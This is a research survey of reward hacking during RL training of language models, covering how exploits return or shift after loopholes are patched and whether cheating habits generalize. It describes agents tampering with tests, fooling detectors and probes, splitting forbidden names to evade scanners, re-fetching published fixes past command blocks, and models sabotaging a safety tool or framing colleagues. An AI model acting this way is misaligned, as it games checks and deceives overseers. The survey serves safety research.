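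That would be displacement, but the two lists of exploits overlap more than this suggests. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears on both. At least five other entries on the new list closely match old ones, including two about restating the patient's words before asking a question, one about explaining at length why a topic matters and one about offering a menu of answers. These are better described as exploits that were rediscovered or that the retraining never removed. Baldo and colleagues do not report whether the new reward model scored the old exploits lower. The nearly unchanged test accuracy does not show whether it did, because a reward model can agree with psychologists about ordinary answers and still overrate stacked questions.

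Excessive brevity is the best candidate for displacement. The new list includes one-word replies, such as a bare "Night," and generic sign-offs. The original list is mostly about padding and includes nothing similar. The added comparisons probably taught the new reward model to favor plainer, shorter replies, and the policy may have taken this too far. If so, the patch created the loophole, as the curated data seem to have done in the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested.

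The way Baldo and colleagues chose the preferred answers could also have made things worse, because all of those answers had scored highly under the old reward model. Any exploit that raised scores and was not yet on the list would therefore have been common among the answers the new model learned to favor.

The new list also comes from a run in which Dynalize was active, so some of its entries may have been caused by the new penalties instead of the new reward model. Checking the unpenalized policies from before and after retraining against both lists would separate the two effects.

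The evidence for the broader result is also limited. One company's team ran the study, using a private dataset and a proprietary reward model for counseling, and tested retraining only in counseling. The main counseling comparison used one run with penalties and one without, although chance affects when hacking takes hold. The same language model wrote the penalties, played the patients and scored the conversations, so the scores might reflect that model's preferences. Two other language models agreed that Dynalize ended higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points compared with 0.45 for the original judge, but they scored the same simulated conversations, and no people rated the results.

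These limits cast more doubt on whether new exploits replaced the old ones than on whether penalties helped. The benefit appeared on both tasks and with every judge, and Dynalize also outperformed unpenalized training on the retrained reward model.

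## Experiments that close a loophole and keep training

The Dynalize retraining test repaired the reward between training runs. In a more direct design, researchers let a policy learn an exploit, close the loophole during the run, keep training the same policy, and record what it does next.

With the hypothetical coding agent, the experiment would start once the agent has learned to edit its tests. An engineer copies the agent, locks the test file for one copy, leaves the other alone and trains both for another week. If hard-coding spreads only in the locked copy, the lock probably caused the switch. If it spreads in both, training would have produced it without the lock. If the locked copy goes back to repairing software, the patch has held for at least that week.

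Few published experiments let a policy learn an exploit, close the loophole, and then keep training. Many introduce the fix at the first training step, so the policy never loses an exploit it has learned. Others leave the loophole open and penalize whatever a detector catches. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) runs patching loops on frozen models, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that hardening cut exploit rates from 6.5% to 0.8%. Neither paper shows how training would respond to a patch.

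### SocioHack's patched regulations

Liu and colleagues built the fullest version of the loop, SocioHack, which uses written rules instead of software tests. Each of its 72 simulated environments describes an institution, a role for the model and a scoring rubric. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations, such as the US rule on company insiders' planned stock sales, and removed the amendments that had closed loopholes people found. Another 20 contain planted loopholes. The last 20 retell the planted cases in invented worlds, so that the model can't rely on what it has read about real institutions.

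The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, receives the rules and the rubric and writes six plans in each round. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out each plan's actions, their consequences, and the points they earn. A plan gets no reward if it breaks a rule. Otherwise, it gets more reward the higher it ranks among the six, plus 0.5 if it beats the best score so far. The system turns each successful exploit into a written patch, adds the patch to the prompt, and continues training. A standard run has ten rounds, or 60 plans.

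Liu and colleagues then measured recall, the share of the removed amendments whose loophole the policy had found. They compared training with three search methods that keep the model frozen but use the same number of plans.

| Method | Weights change? | Patches fed back? | Recall, real regulations | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with patches | Yes | Yes | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
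| 60 independent plans (best-of-N) | No | No | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | No | Yes | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters earlier plans | No | Through the score | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

The trained policy found more loopholes in the real regulations, but the frozen model found nearly as many by making 60 separate attempts. If every real regulation has ten amendments, as the airline-ticket one does, the trained policy found 196 of 320 and the frozen model 172. In the invented worlds, the frozen model's independent attempts beat training by 8.5 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that training gains less there because each environment is built around planted loopholes, which leaves little to discover after the first few.

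The trained policy's lead over best-of-N shrank from 10.6 points after the first successful strategy to 7.5 by the end. If patches had kept driving the policy toward loopholes that a frozen model could not reach, that lead should have grown as plans accumulated. Its lead over the frozen model that saw the same kind of growing patch list did grow, from 12.5 points to 18.4, so changing the weights seems to help a model cope with patches. But the comparison has no run that trained without patches, so it can't show that the patches caused the policy to find anything new.

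One strategy can also match several amendments. In the airline environment, which rewards reaching a destination cheaply, a single plan matched nine of the ten amendments. It combined hidden-city tickets, where the traveler gets off at a layover because the longer trip costs less, with carry-on luggage, advance booking and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off unusual bookings. The plan looks more like a summary of well-known advice than a series of new loopholes found as old ones closed.

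### What larger penalties and longer runs changed

Liu and colleagues tested penalties from zero to 20 times the original size on all 32 real regulations. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed largely flat. These penalties apply to bad outcomes within the scenario. In the social media environment, for example, a plan loses 10 points for a removed post and 100 for a suspended account. A plan that avoids both loses nothing at any penalty size, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of penalizing the use of a loophole.

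Other defenses did little better. In three of the environments, training without a defense recovered 70% of the amendments. Making the model's outputs less varied reduced this to 57%, the best result among the settings tested, but it also reduced the exploration that training relies on.

The researchers also extended training to 100 rounds in five environments.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Round with the best score (starting from 0) | Pass rate in the last round | Amendments recovered |
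|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% | 80% |

Loopholes kept accumulating, and Liu and colleagues describe discovery and patching as "locked in a persistent co-evolution under reward pressure." Yet in the airline environment no later plan beat the best first-round score, and in four of the five environments nothing passed in the last round. The patches seem to have made exploitation less rewarding even though loopholes remained, which fits displacement poorly.

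Liu and colleagues found that later low-scoring plans often kept the old mechanism while matching the wording of the patch, for example in the drug-patent and credit-card environments. Many patches had targeted the visible way of earning points and left the underlying mechanism available. The narrow-patch explanation predicts this, and a patch aimed at the mechanism might have stopped a group of these plans. The paper does not report how many of the 64 drug-patent loopholes shared a mechanism, so there could be far fewer than 64 distinct routes.

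In the drug-patent run, the first patch matched a 2003 US reform that limits how often a patent holder can delay a generic drug, the next ones resembled restrictions from a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and later ones resembled bills that Congress had not passed. Liu and colleagues describe this as a tendency and don't expect it in every environment. A simpler explanation than rediscovery is that the model had read about all of these reforms.

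### Limits of the SocioHack results

The policy's task, as stated in the prompt, is to get the highest score it can under the stated rules. Many of its plans therefore do what the prompt requested, and they count as failures only because they defeat the purpose of the rules. The loop also requires novelty, as Dynalize's proposer did, because a plan that an existing patch covers earns nothing.

Language models did the scoring and matching. To validate the judge that matched plans to amendments, two people labeled 100 pairs and a third settled their disagreements. The judge agreed with the final label on 93 pairs, while the first two people agreed with each other on 83. In three of its seven errors, the judge counted a plan as a match even though the plan did what the amendment requires, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes. An amendment counts as found if any plan matches it, so even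 rare false matches can inflate recall when a method produces many plans.

The policy might have learned to exploit the simulator. To check this, Liu and colleagues showed the policy model 441 pairs of plans, each pair written for the same prompt, and asked which plan the simulator had scored higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This is only partly reassuring, because training reinforces plans the simulator overrates, whether or not the model can identify them when asked.

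The researchers repeated the training with four other models, which recovered between 46% and 52% of the amendments. They did not report results for frozen versions of those models, so it is unclear how much of the recovery came from training.

### Penalizing one exploit out of three

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of displacement in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, where they knew the main exploits in advance. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression using each of several given numbers once to reach a target. The model had to return both its solution and the program that tests it, and it earned full reward whenever the solution passed. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the check that each number appears only once, or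 by changing the numbers to make an easier puzzle. The researchers used a detector that caught every use of the first exploit and nothing else.

The researchers had first trained the model on examples that made cheating more common, so that reinforcement learning would find it more consistently. After this initial training, the model replaced the test in 2.0% of attempts, deleted the check in 1.6% and changed the puzzle in 0.8%. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, it replaced the test in most attempts. With a penalty on detected cheating, it stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26% of attempts. Varying the size of the penalty did not change this pattern.

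The other exploits were available in both sets of runs, but deleting the check became the main exploit only in the runs with the penalty. Ward and colleagues suggest that an undetected exploit has less of an advantage when the model already earns full reward from another one. The same reasoning applies to the locked test file.

The penalty could also mislead developers. Ward and colleagues imagined a developer who sees the reward and the detector's reports but cannot independently check the solutions. Without the researchers' new method, this developer would pick a model trained with the penalty because it appeared free of cheating, but that model cheated in 28% of its attempts.

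This is good evidence that displacement can happen, but not of how often it does. Ward and colleagues chose environments and detectors in which penalties have this effect, and they state, "we do not measure how often this happens in practice." They also applied the penalty from the start of reinforcement learning, so the policy never had to give up an exploit that had already spread. The penalty results come from three runs.

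Six smaller environments, with a model of 135 million parameters, gave similar results. In one, the model answered simple questions, such as the color of a banana, and got extra reward for using "indeed," "actually," "exactly" or "quite." The detector caught all of these words except "indeed." The model often used both "indeed" and "actually" without a penalty, but consistently used "indeed" with one. Since it also learned to use "indeed" without the penalty, the penalty mainly removed the other exploits.

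Ward and colleagues also tried filtering, which drops detected attempts from training instead of penalizing them. Like penalties, filtering nearly eliminated the detectable forms of cheating but left high rates of the undetectable forms. Dropping a detected attempt prevents training from reinforcing it, but an undetected exploit still scores higher than most of the remaining attempts.

Their own method, GRAFT, uses the detector without changing the reward. It adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Detected attempts update only the first set, undetected attempts update both, and the researchers delete the first set after training. In the Countdown experiment, the model kept replacing its tests during training, so it had little to gain from the other exploits and they never spread. This is what we would expect if the penalty caused displacement by removing the reward for the most common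 exploit. After the deletion, the model cheated in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning.

GRAFT depends on what the detector catches. In one of the smaller environments, an addition task, swapping the detectable and undetectable words left the model cheating about 60% of the time. The method can also fail when the model cheats so consistently that no honest attempts remain to learn from.

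### When the detector can be fooled

In the Countdown experiment, the researchers gave the detector a fixed blind spot. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested more realistic detectors, whose errors nobody had planned. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment that checks each answer by calling a function named in the prompt. If the model includes its own version of that function in its answer, the environment runs the model's version. Nobody prompted the model to do this or trained it on examples of it. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiles earned 0.5.

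One detector was a language model that judged each answer, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Each setup had ten training runs with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. When the researchers simply penalized whatever a detector flagged, most runs still learned to cheat, and the resulting models solved far fewer problems than models trained without the loophole.

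A detector's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would suppress cheating. Wong and colleagues built artificial detectors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the correct labels. These suppressed cheating at least as well as the real detectors, including those that were more accurate before training. A real detector makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, so a policy can learn to trigger it, but random errors have no pattern to learn.

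The rewards help explain why a 90% accurate detector with random errors can work. An undetected cheat earns 3.5 points and a detected one earns 0.5, so cheating earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earned about 1.25, since the model was solving roughly 35% of the problems when cheating usually took hold. At 70% accuracy, cheating earns about 1.4 points and honest work about 0.65, because false alarms take more points from honest attempts. The 70% detector therefore needed some luck to work, but it still matched or beat the real detectors.

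The policies got past the real detectors in different ways. Against the language-model judge, exploits more often came with text that made them look like ordinary work. Against the probe, the policy first used errors that the probe had from the start, and later its internal activations shifted so that the probe recognized cheating less well. In both cases, the model kept replacing the test function despite the penalty, but someone relying on the detector could have concluded that it had stopped. OpenAI researchers reported a similar pattern in 2025 after penalizing a model's visible reasoning about cheating.

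*hacktrace* (2026) describes a similar return during longer training. In its experiments with Qwen3-8B, a program earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus a penalty proportional to how suspicious a detector rated it. One detector relied on the words in the program. At first it distinguished shortcuts from honest passes almost perfectly, with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. By step 240 its score had fallen to 0.14, meaning it usually rated honest programs as more suspicious, and shortcuts had returned, making up 46% of passing attempts. A second detector, not used in that training, still flagged 96% of these shortcuts.

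Using the second detector for the penalty worked, but only when the penalty was strong enough and training ran long enough. With a maximum penalty of 1 point, cheating rates were still between 30% and 39% after 120 steps, both under this penalty and under one based on the model's own reports. Over steps 260 to 360, the cheating rate was 0.0% with the second detector and 50.9% with the self-report penalty. With a maximum penalty of 0.5 points, the second detector did worse than self-reports. At that strength, a shortcut that the detector catches with full confidence still earns half a point, while an honest failure earns nothing.

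### Fixes that held, and the effect of chance

Some fixes keep working during further training. Wong and colleagues collected cheating answers from three of their unpenalized runs, trained a probe on them, and repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty. Cheating did not take hold in any of the three. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs with new seeds, but the model's activations shifted away from it about as much as they had with the ordinary probe, so the fix might have failed in a longer run.

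The same team built two other environments, one that rewarded agreeing with patients' suggested diagnoses and one that rewarded biographies for containing many facts, which encouraged the model to make facts up. In some setups, better-designed detectors reduced the unwanted behavior to its level before training. Including easier problems in the coding environment also reduced cheating, with or without a detector.

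Using ten seeds is important because, as *SimHack* found, chance affects when cheating starts. Suppose a patch fails in 30% of runs. A team that tries it three times has a 34% chance of seeing no failures, and a team that tries it ten times has a 3% chance. A single run can also make a patch look less reliable than it is, if the policy happens to find a rare exploit.

A policy can also change exploits when nobody has patched anything. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the tests for programming problems. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but still included real checks, which their own solutions failed. They went back to trying to solve the problems until about step 25, then began rewriting the tests again, this time replacing the checks with print statements, which can't fail. The pattern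 appeared in all five runs of each model. If an engineer had blocked the first kind of rewrite at step 10, the second kind would have appeared about 15 steps later and looked like a response to the patch.

Wu and Tang then replaced the hard problems with easy ones so that honest work would earn more reward. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to rewriting tests. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of the easy problems, still returned to rewriting tests. When Wu and Tang instead limited how many correct answers could influence each training step, both models returned to cheating sooner, and tighter limits made them return even sooner.

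## Whether a model that learned one exploit carries the habit to others

The models in those experiments usually switched to an exploit that had been available from the start, so the rewards alone can explain the switch. If learning the first exploit also made a model more likely to use others, patching that exploit would help less. The failure could then return in environments where training never rewarded cheating. It could also return sooner in environments where training does reward it, because the model would already be trying other exploits.

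Researchers test for this by training a model on some loopholes and then giving it others that weren't in its training. As with the hypothetical agent that copied published fixes, a higher rate of cheating afterward could reflect a new skill instead of a greater willingness to cheat, and a skill that the model uses only on request is a much smaller problem than a habit.

### Loopholes kept out of training

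After struggling to make Qwen 3 models hack through reinforcement learning, EleutherAI researchers used a simpler experiment to separate skill from habit. Each problem in their test bed has a checking program with one of 26 kinds of flaw, plus a hint, presented as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw. Some flaws are trivial, such as accepting any program that contains a particular comment. One of the harder flaws is that the checker computes the expected answers from the same inputs it passes to the program, so the program can replace those inputs with a case that has a known answer. The team fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13.

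After fine-tuning, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits when the prompt asked them to look. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were similarly good at finding exploits, so the gap reflects a difference in habit. If a developer had closed all 13 of the loopholes used in training, this GPT-OSS model would still have cheated on about a quarter of the problems with unfamiliar loopholes, while the Qwen model would rarely have cheated unless asked to.

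With a few exceptions, fine-tuning made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, rather than teaching them new ones. The models also learned from examples of cheating, without any reward for it.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) added a reward to the kind of arithmetic puzzle Ward and colleagues used, in which a model can solve the problem or tamper with the files that define and check it. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then had models imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating, which nobody had asked o4-mini to do. After this step, two Qwen models that had not learned to cheat before cheated in more than 96% of their final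 tests. Repairing an environment therefore doesn't help much if the next model learns from answers that an earlier model produced before the repair.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the habit carried over by giving three models problems from HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. They showed the models up to three tests for each problem and hid the rest. A language model then judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests had simply copied the answers. The share judged to have done so rose from 4% before any training to 41% after training on the puzzle for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had cheated almost entirely by rewriting the checker so that it always reported success. The researchers conclude that models generalize "the disposition to exploit proxy rewards rather than any specific technique."

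Two features of the measurement weaken that conclusion a little. The judge looked only for copied or hard-coded answers, so the test's design partly accounts for the change of technique. The rate covers only solutions that passed the visible tests, so it would also rise if training had made honest solutions rarer. That can't explain the whole increase, though, because if Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had hard-coded no more often than before, its honest passes would have had to fall by about 94% to produce a rate of 41%.

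The third model, Qwen3-8B, helps reconcile the two studies. Hard-coding appeared in only 3% of its passing solutions after it imitated o4-mini, and in 17% after reinforcement learning. EleutherAI likewise found that examples alone barely changed what a larger Qwen 3 model did without being asked. In this family, reinforcement learning seems to have created a habit that training on examples had not.

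Penalizing tampering in the puzzle also made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hard-code less on HumanEval. At larger penalties, its rate fell from 38% to 15%, still five times the rate of the untrained model. Cheating in the puzzle was unusually easy to penalize because every method required the model to alter a file, which a program can detect without knowing the right answer. Deleting the cheating examples before training kept hacking in the puzzle near zero throughout.

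Learning one exploit can even increase failures that look unrelated to it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, although the training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy also raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. But the researchers deliberately trained the model to exploit rewards, so the habit may transfer more than it would in a model that finds a loophole by accident.

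### A toolkit or a general drive

Companies train coding agents on many environments with many different flaws. Earlier experiments generally offered one to three exploits that worked every time, which a model could memorize. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, came closer to company training by using varied hackable coding environments. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, with reinforcement learning alone and never told them that any loopholes existed.

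Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before doing so. One environment ran its tests in many different ways so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. They replaced the programs that run the tests, such as the command shell, with dummies that always report success. In another case, a safeguard scanned submitted code for a forbidden name, and Kimi got past it by writing the name in two halves and joining them.

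The trained models also tried to cheat much more often than the originals in environments held out of training, including *ImpossibleBench* and a chess game against a strong program. In one new environment that rewarded fast parallel computation, the trained model mostly cheated by doing the long calculations before the timer started. The environment's designers had expected cheating models to use more processors than allowed.

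Elsewhere, the models missed shortcuts that the researchers thought were obvious. They tried the first exploit that came up and then stopped, even when it failed because they had misunderstood what earned the reward. In a maze task, the reward function was in a file that the model could have found by looking around. It rarely looked, but when it did, it cheated successfully.

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that training taught the models a wide toolkit of exploits and a "light drive" to use them. A general drive to maximize reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever a score could be gamed, but the gains were largest in coding tasks like those in training and in tasks with obvious scoring. The researchers can't rule out that longer or better-tuned training would have produced that general drive. A small penalty on length may also have discouraged exploration, and almost all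 the environments involved software. They suspect the models' limited ability also played a part, since a general habit of seeking reward would have scored well in training. If so, a more capable model might acquire it.

If the model has learned a toolkit of specific exploits, an engineer can list the ones it used anywhere in training, replay each in every other environment, and expect them to account for most of the trouble. If it has learned a general drive to find exploits, the list gives little protection, because the model will search each new environment for any exploit that works there.

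*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* describes experiments in which models seem to have learned a small set of exploits more than a general habit. Four models read documents that covered three ways to fool a test program, then trained on coding problems where all three worked. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test program early with a signal of success, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a settings file that changed failures into passes. Blocking only a model's preferred exploit would leave a model that had read about the other two.

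The same paper describes how an exploit can outlast the model that learned it. The researchers took several passing programs written by the trained Qwen model and gave them as references on new tasks to other models that had not been trained in this environment. Claude Opus 4.7's submissions contained a confirmed hack 52% of the time with three references and 85% of the time with ten. Fewer than 1% of GPT-5.5's submissions did. Replacing a model that has learned to cheat may therefore not stop the cheating if other agents still read its code.

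### What retraining left behind

Developers can also try to train the habit out. Denison and colleagues tried this in 2024, after small exploits led some models to rewrite their own reward functions, but retraining did not stop them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes the models' original training as an artificial series of environments, each easier to game than the last. The models had not been trained to edit a reward function, and they did it in fewer than 1% of tests in new environments.

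A rate that low means a frozen model rarely misbehaves, but it gives a model still in training a considerable head start on learning the exploit. If the rate were 0.5%, a run of 102,400 rollouts would contain about 500 attempts, as many as it took for some exploits to take hold in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Patching the easy loopholes would not prevent those attempts, so the harder loophole would need its own fix.

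MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a much broader change in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, in its prompt or through invented documents, then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic uses for its real models. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with imagined bad actors and hide its aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. Researchers call this spread from a narrow lesson to general misconduct "emergent misalignment."

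The team then applied RLHF, after which the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. Like a narrow patch, the training fixed only the situations it covered, and a developer who checked only conversations would have believed the problem was gone. Yudelson and Ivanov's summary of the Anthropic work lists three measures that did succeed: preventing the hacking, safety training on more varied situations, and inoculation prompting. The list does not include closing the loophole after the model has learned to use it.

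Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat in most runs, even though some had prompts asking them not to, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. In the worst runs, the average rate of misconduct across the tests was between about 4% and 15%, mostly from two tests in which a model could disable a monitor or frame a colleague. One model framed the colleague in 65% of attempts, but a comparison model trained without any loopholes had also drifted toward misconduct.

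Their work also shows that knowing about an exploit does little by itself to make a model use it. After training on about 70,000 invented documents, models mentioned the exploits in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before. In coding tasks without hints, they still almost never used the exploits. EleutherAI's Qwen results also suggest that knowing about a loophole is separate from being inclined to use it.

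In several long runs, the reward fell to nearly zero and the models then learned to cheat again, more robustly than before. As in Wu and Tang's runs, the cheating returned even though no one had patched it, and Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this.

### Permission instead of prohibition

Inoculation prompting leaves the loophole open and changes the training prompts so that they ask for the unwanted behavior. In *Inoculation Prompting*, for example, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning to game tests by training it on solutions that did so, with prompts that asked for code that works only on the provided tests. These prompts are removed when the model is in use. The idea is that the model learns to cheat only when asked. Prompts that drew out more of the behavior before training also protected better against it.

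In the Anthropic study, prompts that allowed reward hacking during training greatly reduced the wider misconduct, while strict warnings against hacking increased that misconduct. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for something forbidden learns to associate success with breaking rules, and permission prevents this. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses such prompts in training Claude, as a backstop against undetected hacks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that prohibitions reduced exploits, which is compatible with the Anthropic result because they instructed models after training, when rewards were no longer encouraging exploits.

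Yudelson and Ivanov got a different result with the strict warning, which did not make their models misbehave more widely. Partway through training, after the models had learned to cheat, they added a prompt calling such behavior evil or profoundly unsafe. Cheating and reward both fell, then soon recovered as the models rediscovered how to cheat. The models' reasoning never mentioned the new rule.

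Attempts to reproduce the benefit of permission, or inoculation, have also had mixed results. Khalifa and colleagues found that the model almost stopped cheating once they removed the inoculation instruction, though it solved fewer puzzles honestly early in training and only partly recovered. Golechha and colleagues compared six prompts in one small model and found that the inoculation prompts led to the most misconduct in the two main tests, the reverse of Anthropic's finding. The researchers regard these results as unclear.

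Even when the method works, certain prompts can bring the behavior back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes eight copies of GPT-4.1 that learned to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They later gave misaligned answers under several other prompts, including a harmless one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) similarly reports that the original phrase, or a close paraphrase, can trigger the bad behavior again. A reward hack could return this way if a customer's instructions happened to resemble the permission given in training. This would involve no search, in training or by the model, because the failure would have been present all along and appeared only under certain prompts.

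### Cheating where a grader is visible

Anthropic's third study, by Qi and colleagues in August 2026, examined how flawed tasks affect a model's behavior. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the team trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The resulting model, which they named "Hacker Opus," cheated readily on graded tasks. It also hacked when placed in a replica of the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

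Outside graded tasks, the model that had learned the exploit behaved no worse than the ordinary Opus model. It refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet when someone urged it to. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible to it. The habit had therefore carried over to new tasks, including harmful ones, but mainly where the model had reason to expect a score.

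Closing one loophole would therefore leave the model ready to exploit the next graded environment, though ordinary conversations might never have been affected. This also makes the patch harder to check. A test with an obvious grader could overstate how often the model cheats in normal use, while a test without one could miss the habit entirely. Running the same task with and without an obvious grader would show the difference.

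The result is hard to reconcile with the findings of MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose model misbehaved in settings where nothing was being scored. Yudelson and Ivanov, who also found no wider misconduct, consider several reasons why such studies might disagree. The choice of model is probably not the main reason, since both of their models became broadly misaligned when trained on examples of insecure code. Memorizing a few exploits might teach a model that it is a cheater in general, while learning many varied ones might teach it only the exploits themselves. Or the invented documents might connect cheating with malice before training starts, although Anthropic also found misconduct in models that had learned of the exploits from prompts. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post says that several private attempts to produce wider misconduct through reinforcement learning failed and went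 unpublished. If so, wider misconduct is less common than the published results suggest.

The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist, as summarized by Astral Codex Ten, offers another division, between reflexes and goal-seeking. Reflexes, such as a clickbait style of writing, need no planning and appear everywhere. Goal-seeking, such as a long search for test answers, depends on what the situation rewards, so it stays with graded tasks. On this account, a model would use the openings and sign-offs that preference training encourages in every conversation, but it would exploit test suites only when graded. Nostalgebraist bases this on everyday work with two recent models that have a reputation for cheating on benchmarks, in which he saw the annoying habits but no hacking. Programming is the difficult case, because coding agents at ordinary companies often work beside automated tests, which may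 resemble a grader enough to trigger the exploits.

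## What developers report from training coding agents

Companies train coding agents on the same kind of task that many of these experiments used, but on a far larger scale. One training step for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* used about 25,000 rollouts, a third as many as Lyu and colleagues used in a whole run. Several developers have described what their agents did after the developers closed a loophole.

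### Why the answer is within reach

Repository tasks usually start from a bug that somebody has already fixed. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes packing the unrepaired project into a container, a self-contained copy of the software and everything it needs to run.

Every such task therefore has a published answer. Git, the program most projects use to record their history, stores each saved version as a commit. A copy of a project can include commits made after the bug, so an agent can list them with one command and copy the fix. This is called solution leakage.

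Besides version history, the answer can also leak through build files. If developers build the project with the repair in place, the build can leave logs, compiled files and caches that contain the answer. An agent with internet access can also find the answer online. Xiaomi's team recorded an agent that had to fix a Windows bug in pytest, a testing tool. The agent installed a later release and read the repaired code. Another agent, asked to correct an error message in the astronomy library Astropy, downloaded the relevant file from the project's public page.

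Creating tasks by inserting bugs into working projects doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer is the original code, which is often still online. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes about 800,000 tasks that the Qwen team made largely this way.

### New routes to the same fix

Qwen3-Coder-Next is a model for coding agents. Its developers knew from earlier work that agents could read later commits, so they removed those commits, the branches and tags that could lead to them, and the stored address of each project's online copy.

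Later in reinforcement learning, the team writes, "many new ways of reward hacking emerge." Some agents reconnected their local copy to GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, or downloaded the whole project again. Others fetched the history with general download tools such as curl. The team kept internet access because agents need it to install packages and read documentation, and wrote a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a code repository and the name of a network tool, such as git, curl or wget. The agent then receives a message that the action is prohibited.

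The team inspected transcripts by hand and concluded that the improved rule had "effectively eliminated" reward hacking. But its account of the episode omits what share of rollouts tried these commands at any stage and how many transcripts the researchers read afterward. The number of transcripts matters because if one rollout in 100 still copied the fix, someone who read 50 random transcripts would have about a 60% chance of finding no copying.

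This is displacement if judged by the unearned result, because the agents still passed the tests by copying the published fix. But the team seems to have removed the later commits before this training began, so the policy probably never lost an exploit it had learned. As in Lyu and colleagues' runs with a blocked pattern, the easiest route was closed from the start and the policy learned another, in this case getting the fix online, which had been possible all along.

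The developers say the agents learned these commands as they became more capable. Longer attempts may also have contributed, since an agent that takes more turns has more chances to try something unintended. In the run with the blocker, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130.

The new rule is also fairly narrow because it looks for particular text. It would not have stopped Xiaomi's pytest agent, which used a package installer and no repository link. An agent could also write a short program that assembles the address from pieces, much as Kimi K2.5 hid a forbidden name from a scanner in Yudelson and Ivanov's experiment. The Qwen team's inspection apparently found nothing of this kind, but longer training might produce it.

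### Whether any fixed reward can last

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team argues that no fixed reward function can stay effective as a policy becomes more capable. The team says each improved checker works only until the policy outgrows it, and developers must then improve it again.

The team first reviewed rollouts by a version of Qwen-Turbo and recorded seven kinds of behavior that could be shortcuts. The team had already removed later commits from the environments and disabled the network for tasks that did not need it.

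| Behavior | Share of rollouts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the version history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Shaping the repair around the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
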